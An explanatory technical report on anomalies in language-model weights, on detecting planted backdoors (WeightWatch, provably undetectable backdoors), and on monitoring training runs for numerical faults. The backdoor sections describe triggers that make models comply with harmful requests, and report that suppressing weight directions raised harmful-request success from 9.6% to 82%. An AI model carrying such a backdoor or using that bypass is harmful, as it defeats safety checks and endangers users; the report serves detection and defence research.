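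This failure was already known, so the activation anomaly did not uncover it, but the anomaly did lead to a new prediction. The first attention layer treats some different tokens alike, and short sequences of them also produced unusually large activations. A filter for repeated words would therefore miss part of the problem. Yona and colleagues did not measure how often such sequences make a model fail, and they could not explain why the drift sometimes reveals training text.

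The published locations also connect this failure to super weights. In Llama-7B, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, one of the sink neurons that Yona and colleagues identified is the neuron whose output the super weight multiplies. The model can therefore lose the ability to generate coherent text if this part of the network stops working, or stray from its task if the same part responds to the wrong tokens. Wesel reports that Yu and colleagues considered super weights unrelated to attention sinks, but this overlap suggests that the two are closely linked in these models. Wesel also found that removing the super weights in Qwen3-MoE reduced the attention on the first token.

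### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker adds during training. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a short phrase. It then does what the attacker intended, for example complying with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

Loss and benchmarks miss a backdoor because test data almost never contain the trigger. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 2.7 × 10²⁰ four-token sequences, far too many to try. An attacker can also train the model on ordinary examples so that its behavior without the trigger stays the same.

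Measurements of activations have the same difficulty. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that some attention heads in backdoored models attend much more to trigger tokens than to other tokens, while clean models show no such difference. This pattern appears only when the trigger is in the text, however. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tried to separate prompts with and without a trigger by finding the main directions in which their activations varied. This worked when the data included 313 prompts with the trigger, but not when it included only 10.

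### Reading new behavior from a weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan's own method, WeightWatch, starts from the weights. It applies when someone has fine-tuned a public base model and released the result without the training data. Here ΔW is the fine-tuned matrix minus the base matrix. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple parts:

- ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v and writes to one output direction u, with strength σ. The idea is that the strongest parts correspond to what the model learned in fine-tuning. WeightWatch works in three steps:

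1. In each layer, take the 20 strongest output directions of the attention output matrix and the 20 strongest of the feed-forward output matrix.
2. Run ordinary conversations through the model and record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each direction.
3. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

The third step limits false alarms. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has about a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations.

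Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type. LoRA, the method that needs the fewest computing resources, trains small matrices that change the weights in only a few directions.

| How the backdoor was added | Trigger types | Triggered completions flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 5 | 100% for four types, 66.7% for one | 0.20–0.42% |
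| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 100%, 100% and 93.3% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper summarizes its detection rates as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7% result. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to trigger words that were also common in the ordinary chats and so widened the normal range. Detection was much better in a repeat with different trigger words. The strong results for full fine-tuning matter most, because full fine-tuning can change the weights in every direction, which can make a backdoor harder to detect.

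These rates measure how often WeightWatch notices a backdoor when someone uses it, not whether it can find one before release. To audit a model, Zhong and Raghunathan look at the conversations that produce the most extreme similarities, which can reveal a backdoor only if one of those conversations contains the trigger. The method also needs the base model's weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan analyzed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection ranged from perfect to nearly random, depending on the model. A backdoor already in the base model would not appear in the difference between the base and fine-tuned weights.

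Some training data leaves no strong direction in the weights. Political material made up 1.7% to 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but a keyword search of the descriptions of the model's directions found nothing political. The tests used standard backdoor designs, so they do not show how WeightWatch would perform against an attacker who spread the change over many weak directions.

The directions can also help an attacker. Zhong and Raghunathan suppressed some of them and added a short prompt, which raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82% in a model trained to resist such requests.

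Fierro and Roger suggested a more targeted comparison in 2025. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behavior and another to show its opposite, then subtract one weight change from the other to get a direction in weight space that represents the behavior. They report preliminary evidence that when narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave more broadly, the weight update is more similar to an "evil" direction built this way. The method needs no trigger, but it requires knowing what kind of behavior to look for.

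### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored model from one without a backdoor noticeably better than by guessing. The exact guarantee depends on how much of the model the inspector can see.

If an inspector can only send inputs and read outputs, an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it activates only on inputs with a valid signature. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. Someone who could read the weights might still notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

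The proof for inspectors with full access to the weights covers much simpler networks, which have one hidden layer with random, fixed weights. Training adjusts only the weights that combine that layer's outputs. The attacker secretly changes the distribution of the random weights and then trains the network honestly. Detecting the change would require solving a problem that researchers believe is infeasible, even for an inspector who also has the training data. In these networks, norms, singular values and any other quantity that a computer can calculate efficiently would look normal.

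The full-access proof does not apply directly to language models, where training changes every layer. It also shows only that some backdoors are undetectable, so a method such as WeightWatch can still catch many real ones. But passing such a test does not prove in general that a model has no backdoor.

Defenders may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss averaging a model's predictions over slightly noisy copies of each input, which can stop a trigger that depends on small, precise changes to the input. They also show that a backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent, so fine-tuning a suspect model does not reliably remove one.

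### The link to ordinary training faults

Massive activations are involved in both super weights and the repeated-word failure, and a similar outlier amplified the single-bit faults in OPT-125M. This is good evidence that extreme activations create weak points. But extreme activations are normal in many successful models, and glitch tokens come from a mismatch between the vocabulary and the training text. None of these weaknesses requires a numerical error during training.

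There is much less evidence about the faults that do disrupt training. The studies of norm drift, loss spikes, biased rounding and runaway experts described earlier measured stability, loss and benchmark scores, but did not test whether a model with the fault was easier to attack than a matching model without it. Such faults could make a model more exploitable, but for now that is speculation.

The connection between accidental anomalies and planted backdoors is also weak. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes work in which backdoors persisted better when their triggers used attention sinks. The attacker exploited the sinks, which are a normal feature of the model, but the sinks did not create the backdoors.

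If outliers amplify bit faults, models trained without outliers should withstand those faults better. Liu and Chen's results with rotation suggest this, but rotation changes a model that has already been trained. Researchers could test this part of the question more directly, and fairly easily, by flipping bits in the gated-attention or outlier-safe models described earlier and in ordinary models of the same size.

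## What to measure in the weights during training

The norm of a weight matrix is a poor warning sign because norms rise and fall in healthy runs too. Researchers have gotten earlier warnings by measuring which directions a matrix acts on and how it has changed recently. These measurements take little compute, but researchers know much less about how often they raise false alarms.

### Stable rank and effective rank

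Two common summaries show how much a few directions dominate a matrix. Both start from its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …:

- stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁²
- effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

A matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 12/9, or about 1.33, because the squares add up to 12 and the largest square is 9. The shares pᵢ are 0.75 for the first value and about 0.083 for each of the others, which gives an effective rank of about 2.31. If all four singular values were equal, both measures would be 4.

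Stable rank depends only on how much of the sum of squared singular values comes from the largest one. A matrix with singular values 3, √3, 0 and 0 also has a stable rank of 1.33, although it uses only two directions. Its effective rank is about 1.75, lower than that of the previous example.

Definitions of effective rank vary. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) calculates it from the singular values without squaring them, which would give 3.46 instead of 2.31 in the first example. Figures from different sources are comparable only if they use the same formula.

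A low rank is not necessarily bad. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026) cites a proof that links lower stable rank to better performance on new data. It also tracked stable rank and effective rank in the output layers of 3-billion-parameter models. Among models trained with Muon, effective rank separated those that overfitted from those that did not.

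### Why recent updates reveal more than the weights

The current weights are the sum of the initial weights and every change since. A fault that began recently has contributed only a small part of that sum. The change in the weights over the last few hundred steps, ΔW, leaves out everything earlier, so the fault makes up a larger share of ΔW.

Suppose a weight matrix has four singular values of 10, and a healthy update would add 0.1 to each. A fault changes the update's singular values to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in the same four directions. The stable rank of the update drops from 4 to 1.33, but the stable rank of the weights drops only to 3.88.

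The window should be long enough for consistent errors to stand out from random ones, which accumulate more slowly. Making the window four times as long doubles the ratio of consistent to random error, but it also mixes a new fault with more of the healthy training before it.

Developers often already save the necessary checkpoints. The training system in *K2-Horizon* wrote one about every 250 steps but usually kept only those from every 5,000th step permanently. A monitor that compares weights 500 steps apart would therefore have to run before the system deletes the intermediate checkpoints.

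### Spectral Alignment

*Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* proposes a measurement that combines the weights with the data passing through them. Let u₁ be the input direction that a layer's weight matrix stretches most. For each input vector h, the spectral alignment is the cosine similarity between h and u₁:

- (h·u₁)/(‖h‖‖u₁‖)

In a healthy layer, some inputs should point along u₁ and others against it. If four inputs have alignments of 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.2, the average is 0. If the alignments become −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.2, all the inputs lie on one side and the average is −0.2. The sign of u₁ is arbitrary, so a shift in the average away from 0 in either direction is a warning.

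One-sided inputs can make the spectral norm grow. Let g be the gradient with respect to the layer's output and v₁ the output direction that corresponds to u₁. A small step of plain gradient descent changes the spectral norm by about:

- −η Σ (h·u₁)(g·v₁)

The sum runs over the inputs, so their contributions can cancel when the inputs lie on both sides of u₁ and are more likely to add up when nearly all lie on one side. The researchers proved that in a simple network without attention or normalization, strong alignment makes the spectral norm grow. They then tested the measurement in two transformers that failed for different reasons.

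| | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of failure | Rounding errors in FlashAttention | Learning rate five times that of the stable run |
| Matrix measured | Keys, layer 2 | Feed-forward input, layer 10 |
| Average alignment reaches about −0.2 | Step 6,671 | Step 76 |
| Spectral norm looks abnormal | About step 8,000 | No step reported |
| Loss explodes | About step 11,000 | About step 647 |

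In GPT-2, the warning came about 1,300 steps before the spectral norm looked abnormal and 4,300 steps before the loss exploded. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it came about 570 steps before the loss exploded. The average stayed near zero in both stable runs.

Other measurements were harder to interpret. A spectral norm of 7.5 was normal in the GPT-2 experiment, while a value of about 2.5 preceded failure in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The stable rank was about 9 in both GPT-2 runs, but in the failing Qwen run it stayed near 400 until just before the failure. The spectral norm of the gradient of GPT-2's key matrix even fell as the fault developed, from 0.08 to 0.01.

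The result was consistent across two different failures, which is encouraging, but the researchers chose which layers to examine after seeing where the spectral norm had grown. A live monitor would have to check every layer, so false alarms would be more likely. Outlier features are large for most tokens, so they could also push healthy inputs to one side.

The calculation takes little compute. Developers can usually find u₁ by multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose a few times, without computing all the singular values. Each round takes about as much compute as passing two tokens through the layer. Developers can also save the inputs and weights and do the calculation on another machine.

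### Updates after an injected attention fault

Huang and colleagues started from a known fault and worked out how it should affect the weight updates. Biased rounding errors in attention push the query and key weights in a consistent direction, so the updates to those weights should concentrate in a few directions.

To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active for each token. In the backward pass of attention, they cut off fraction bits from the saved output and the incoming gradient. BF16 normally stores seven fraction bits, but the damaged runs kept two, one or none. With no fraction bits, 1.9 becomes 1 and 3.7 becomes 2.

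At step 15,000 of the harshest run, the last 500 steps' updates to the query, key and value weights had 51% of the stable rank and 87% of the effective rank seen in a healthy run. The accumulated weights had 96% and 97%, so the fault was much harder to see in them. The size of the updates was also nearly normal, at 104% of the healthy value.

The loss was still falling at that point, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, was still improving. The loss began to rise near step 19,000, and near step 36,000 in the run that kept one fraction bit.

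### Measuring the query-key product

Because the query matrix W_q and the key matrix W_k affect attention scores only through their product, F = W_qW_kᵀ, Huang and colleagues also measured how this product changed. With the matrices on the right taken from the start of the window, the change is:

- ΔF = ΔW_q W_kᵀ + W_q ΔW_kᵀ + ΔW_q ΔW_kᵀ

For example, if the matrices are single numbers that rise from 3 to 3.1 and from 2 to 2.2, their product rises from 6 to 6.82. The three terms contribute 0.2, 0.6 and 0.02 to this increase. The last term is small when both updates are small, so the first two usually give a good approximation.

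Measuring the product avoids false alarms when one matrix grows and the other shrinks by the same factor, because ΔF is then zero. This rescaling can still affect later training, so developers should also track each matrix's norm.

The product was also more sensitive to mild faults. At step 35,000 of the run with one fraction bit, the effective rank of the separate updates was 16.6% below the healthy run's, and the effective rank of the first two terms of ΔF was 25.8% below. With two fraction bits, the mildest fault, the gaps were 3.5% and 9.9%. Huang and colleagues report no rise in the loss with two bits, so the 9.9% gap could be an early warning or a harmless difference.

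For a model with 4,000 entries per token vector, F has 16 million entries per head, but the head's much smaller size limits the rank of F. Huang and colleagues therefore calculated its singular values from a small matrix, which reduced the time for an F of this size from 3.6 seconds to 0.12 seconds on one chip. At that speed, checking 1,024 heads would take about two minutes on one chip, and a large run could divide the work among many chips.

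### What to measure in a router

The LongCat-Flash developers monitored the similarity between the router's vectors for different experts. This measure can be misleading, because adding the same vector to every expert's vector makes the vectors more alike without changing the routing.

Suppose two experts have the router vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a similarity of 0.96. For the token (2, 1), the scores change from 2 and 1 to 11 and 10, but the first expert still gets 73% of the probability.

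Public models can also differ in similarity without differing in routing entropy. The average similarity is about 0 in GPT-OSS-120B and 0.5 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but the average entropy of the routing probabilities is 94.4% of the maximum in both.

Huang and colleagues recommend per-token router entropy as the better signal. If pᵢ is the probability that the router gives to expert i, the entropy for one token is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With 128 experts, it can be at most log 128, or about 4.85. Token counts can stay perfectly balanced even when the entropy falls to zero, if the router gives all of each token's probability to one expert but favors different experts for different tokens.

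The experiments varied the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of load balancing. Without load balancing, higher learning rates made entropy fall earlier and further. With load balancing, entropy recovered in several runs after an early fall, but stayed low at the highest learning rate, 0.05. Small batches also made recovery less likely. At a learning rate of 0.01, entropy recovered with batches of 384 sequences but fell much lower with 96 or 24.

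An early fall in entropy is therefore not enough to justify an alarm. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also warns that routing can change sharply early in training before it settles. A low value does not prove that a model is faulty either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average entropy is only about half the maximum, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether this comes from its design or from a training problem. They also do not report how long a fall in entropy precedes a failure.

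Healthy runs provide examples of normal values. *Tying the Loop* (2026) found that routing entropy stayed well above zero and router scores stayed in a stable range across several ways of sharing experts between layers. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports no dead experts in a model with 460 experts. The ten busiest received 4.09% of the traffic, compared with 2.17% under equal loads. But the routing log ended at step 4,000, and the developers released the checkpoint from step 5,161, so the log doesn't cover the last 22% of training.

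Some router faults require other measurements. *Motif 3* describes tracking the highest similarity between the outputs of different experts, which can reveal experts that have learned the same function. *Supercharging Olmo-core* recommends counting both the tokens the router assigns to each expert and the tokens the expert processes, because the counts differ when an expert reaches its capacity.

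### What the signals detect and cost

Collecting the measurements can take longer than calculating them. According to *Step 3.5 Flash*, a run on 4,096 GPUs produced nearly 6 million messages per training step, or about 1,500 per GPU. Combining them during the step would have added several seconds and roughly doubled the training time.

StepFun built a separate metrics server instead. Each GPU sends its measurements to the server and continues training without waiting for a reply. When all the GPUs have reported the end of a step, the server combines the results and stores them. This reduced the time added by measurement to about 0.1 seconds per step, which would be 2.5% of a four-second step.

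*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports an overhead of about 9% for its tools that record a model's internal state. Developers can reduce such overhead by measuring less often. The Motif developers collected measurements of their model's experts at intervals, and only on the last micro-batch of a step. A check that takes as long as ten training steps adds only 2% to training time if it runs every 500 steps.

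The table compares the main signals, including several from earlier sections. Warning time is the time between the first reported sign and the visible change in the loss or gradient norm.

| Signal | Fault | Warning observed | Cost | Known or likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall gradient norm | Loss spikes | At most 10 steps | Almost none | Harmless rescaling of weights |
| Spectral Alignment | Loss explosions | 4,300 and 570 steps | Layer inputs and a few multiplications | None in two stable runs; outlier features may cause some |
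| Effective rank of updates | Biased attention gradients | About 4,000 steps | Two recent checkpoints | Healthy fine-tuning |
| Largest attention logit | Growing attention scores | About 2 billion tokens | Small if the attention code returns it | Large but stable logits |
| Routing entropy | Router relying on one expert per token | Not measured | Small, since the router computes the probabilities | Early falls that recover |
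| Router-weight similarity | Redundant experts | Not measured | Very small | High similarity in healthy models |
| Expert norm ratios | Dying or runaway experts | Loss did not react | Output norms of all experts | None reported |
| BF16 logits compared with FP32 | Time-bomb spikes | Error grew before each failure | An extra output-layer calculation | Large errors in runs that did not fail |

Standard FlashAttention does not return the largest attention logit, so Huang and colleagues consider it impractical to monitor without changing the code. Motif 3's attention code, however, already tracked it.

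### A monitoring plan

A practical plan would take measurements that need little compute at every step and more compute-intensive ones less often. The plan below combines checks that researchers have mostly tested separately, so its overall reliability is unknown.

| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| Every step | Loss; overall and per-layer gradient norms; largest attention logit in each head; tokens and output norm for each expert |
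| Every 250 to 500 steps | Norm, stable rank and effective rank of each layer's update; change in each head's query-key product; Spectral Alignment; routing entropy; BF16 and FP32 output logits; squared gradients compared with Adam's second moment |
| Every few thousand steps | Benchmark scores; accuracy of a quantized copy; sensitivity to weight noise; equality of weights that should be identical |

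The equality check should run more often if it takes little compute, because a mismatch is always an error. Measurements that need data should use the same texts each time. Otherwise, a change in the result could come from the texts instead of the model.

For every measurement, the log should include the smallest, median and largest values, and the layer, head or expert that produced each extreme. The GPT-2 failure began in a single layer. A fault like that would be easy to miss in the charts from Huang and colleagues' tests, which show averages and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile for a 28-layer model.

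Alarms should go off only when a change lasts. The K2-Horizon loss monitor required ten high losses in a row before it restarted a run, and a weight monitor could similarly require two or three abnormal readings. Requiring a second, related signal would reduce false alarms further. In the harshest run with an attention fault, the effective rank of the query-key changes was about 13% below normal at step 15,000, while routing entropy was within 0.6% of normal. This combination suggests a fault in attention rather than in the router.

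### What to do after an alarm

The first response should be to find the cause, since an alarm can come from a harmless change. A reasonable order is:

1. Save the weights, optimizer state and current batch, and stop the automatic deletion of older checkpoints.
2. Check for planned changes to the data, learning rate, batch size or text length.
3. Repeat the step on another machine. If the code is supposed to give identical results but does not, suspect the hardware.
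4. Freeze the checkpoint and recompute the suspect part in FP32, such as the backward pass of attention or the output layer.
5. If the fault is real, correct it and restart from a checkpoint that precedes the first abnormal reading.

Planned changes to training can easily set off an alarm, so a monitor needs a new baseline after each one. When the 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model entered its second phase, its developers changed the training data and discarded the optimizer state. The average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10, above both thresholds of the monitor's notification test.

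Recomputing in FP32 can distinguish a numerical error from a real instability. It removed nearly all of the excess gradient in the FlashAttention-3 failure, but made almost no difference in the smaller transformer that became unstable at a high learning rate.

The fault may be much older than the rise in the loss, which affects where to restart. In Huang and colleagues' harshest run, the updates were already abnormal at step 15,000, so restarting from step 18,750, just before the loss rose, would not have gone back far enough. Restarting without correcting the attention code would also let the fault develop again.

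Automatic restarts need human supervision too. The K2-Horizon monitor could resume from the same bad checkpoint repeatedly. The developers deliberately allowed this so that engineers could see repeated failures at one step and know to restart from an earlier checkpoint.

### Injected faults and healthy comparison runs

Huang and colleagues' test gives good evidence that updates can reveal a persistent attention fault before the loss does, but the fault was artificial. They rounded numbers toward zero instead of to the nearest available number, as is usual, and their harshest setting removed all seven fraction bits of BF16. A natural fault may be weaker or affect only one layer. The FlashAttention-3 failure would be a useful next test because the researchers also trained a matching run with FP32 attention.

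The percentages in the test also depend on comparison with a healthy run that has the same settings, and a developer training a very large model cannot normally afford a second run. The run's own history can help. In the healthy run, the effective rank of the updates rose at first and then leveled off, so a later, lasting fall would be noticeable without a second run.

Smaller runs with the same recipe can provide another baseline, but a threshold that works for one model design may not work for another. *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining* (2026) found spectral norms 10 to 30 times higher in models that represent each weight matrix as a product of two narrow matrices than in ordinary models trained with AdamW.

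Normal values for these measurements also depend on the optimizer. Muon makes the singular values of each update nearly equal, so *Musec* measured nearly the maximum effective rank in Muon's updates for every type of weight matrix it tracked. Under Muon, a consistent fault may therefore be visible only in the sum of many updates.

### Natural phases in healthy training

Internal measurements can switch between rising and falling while a model is learning normally. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues passed 15,000 texts through each checkpoint they examined of the public OLMo-2 and Pythia models and collected the final vector of each text's last token. They then used RankMe, the effective rank of the centered vectors, to measure how many directions the vectors used.

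They found three phases:

1. While the learning rate rises at the start of training, the vectors quickly collapse onto a few directions.
2. The effective rank then grows two- to threefold. During this phase, the models' predictions come to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text more closely.
3. Later, the effective rank falls again as the vectors concentrate along their main directions. Most of the improvement in answering factual questions comes in this phase.

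The loss fell almost steadily throughout. OLMo-2 7B went through further expansion and contraction late in training, so the pattern does not always end after three phases. An alarm that treated every fall in effective rank as a fault would go off just as the model was gaining useful abilities.

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a simple mathematical model when some tokens were much more common than others and the vectors had fewer entries than there were tokens. Both conditions hold in ordinary language models, which suggests that the phases are a normal result of training. These measurements are of activations, so weight updates may not go through the same phases.

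Updates can concentrate in healthy training too. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* found that when a model was trained to favor answers people prefer, much of the change gathered in a few leading directions, while a smaller part remained spread over many others. A monitor calibrated during pretraining could wrongly flag this as an attention fault. Later training can also change the effective rank of activations. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on example answers increased it, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers reduced it.

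### False alarms over many runs

Even an alarm with a low false-alarm rate can go off often when it covers a whole model. Suppose a monitor checks five measurements in each of 28 layers every 500 steps for a million steps. That makes 280,000 checks. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, the run will produce about 28 false alarms.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured false-alarm rates over a large collection of real runs, which neither the Spectral Alignment study nor Huang and colleagues did. It tested monitors that use logged training curves, such as loss, reward and gradient norm, but not weights. The researchers collected 100 failed runs and 200 matched healthy ones from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each monitor checked a run at up to four points and could raise one alarm. The researchers set the thresholds to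 allow about one false alarm per five healthy runs.

| Monitor | Failures caught |
|---|---|
| Loss-spike rule | 17% |
| Gradient-norm rule | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% |
| Decision trees using statistics of the curves | 41% |

A threshold on KL divergence, which measures how far a model's predictions have moved from a reference model's, caught 51% of the failures. But Zhao and colleagues excluded it from the comparison because they had used KL divergence to label 38 of the failures.

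The decision trees' warnings came a median of 60% of the planned run before the failure, so the trees may have detected risky runs instead of faults that had already begun. The language models did somewhat better than chance just before a failure. When the failure was 2% of the planned run away, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each ranked a failing run above a healthy one 73% of the time. When it was 10% away, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 67% of the time and Claude Opus 5 61%.

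If all the runs had used the same amount of compute, stopping each one when the decision trees raised an alarm would have saved the equivalent of 20 full runs among the failures. It would also have cut healthy runs short, losing the equivalent of 34 full runs of training.

False alarms become a bigger problem when failures are rare. If 50 of 1,000 runs failed, a monitor with these rates would catch about 20 failures and raise about 190 false alarms. Weight measurements may do better because they are closer to the cause of a fault. Testing that would require checkpoints from many failed and healthy runs, but developers often delete those from failed runs.
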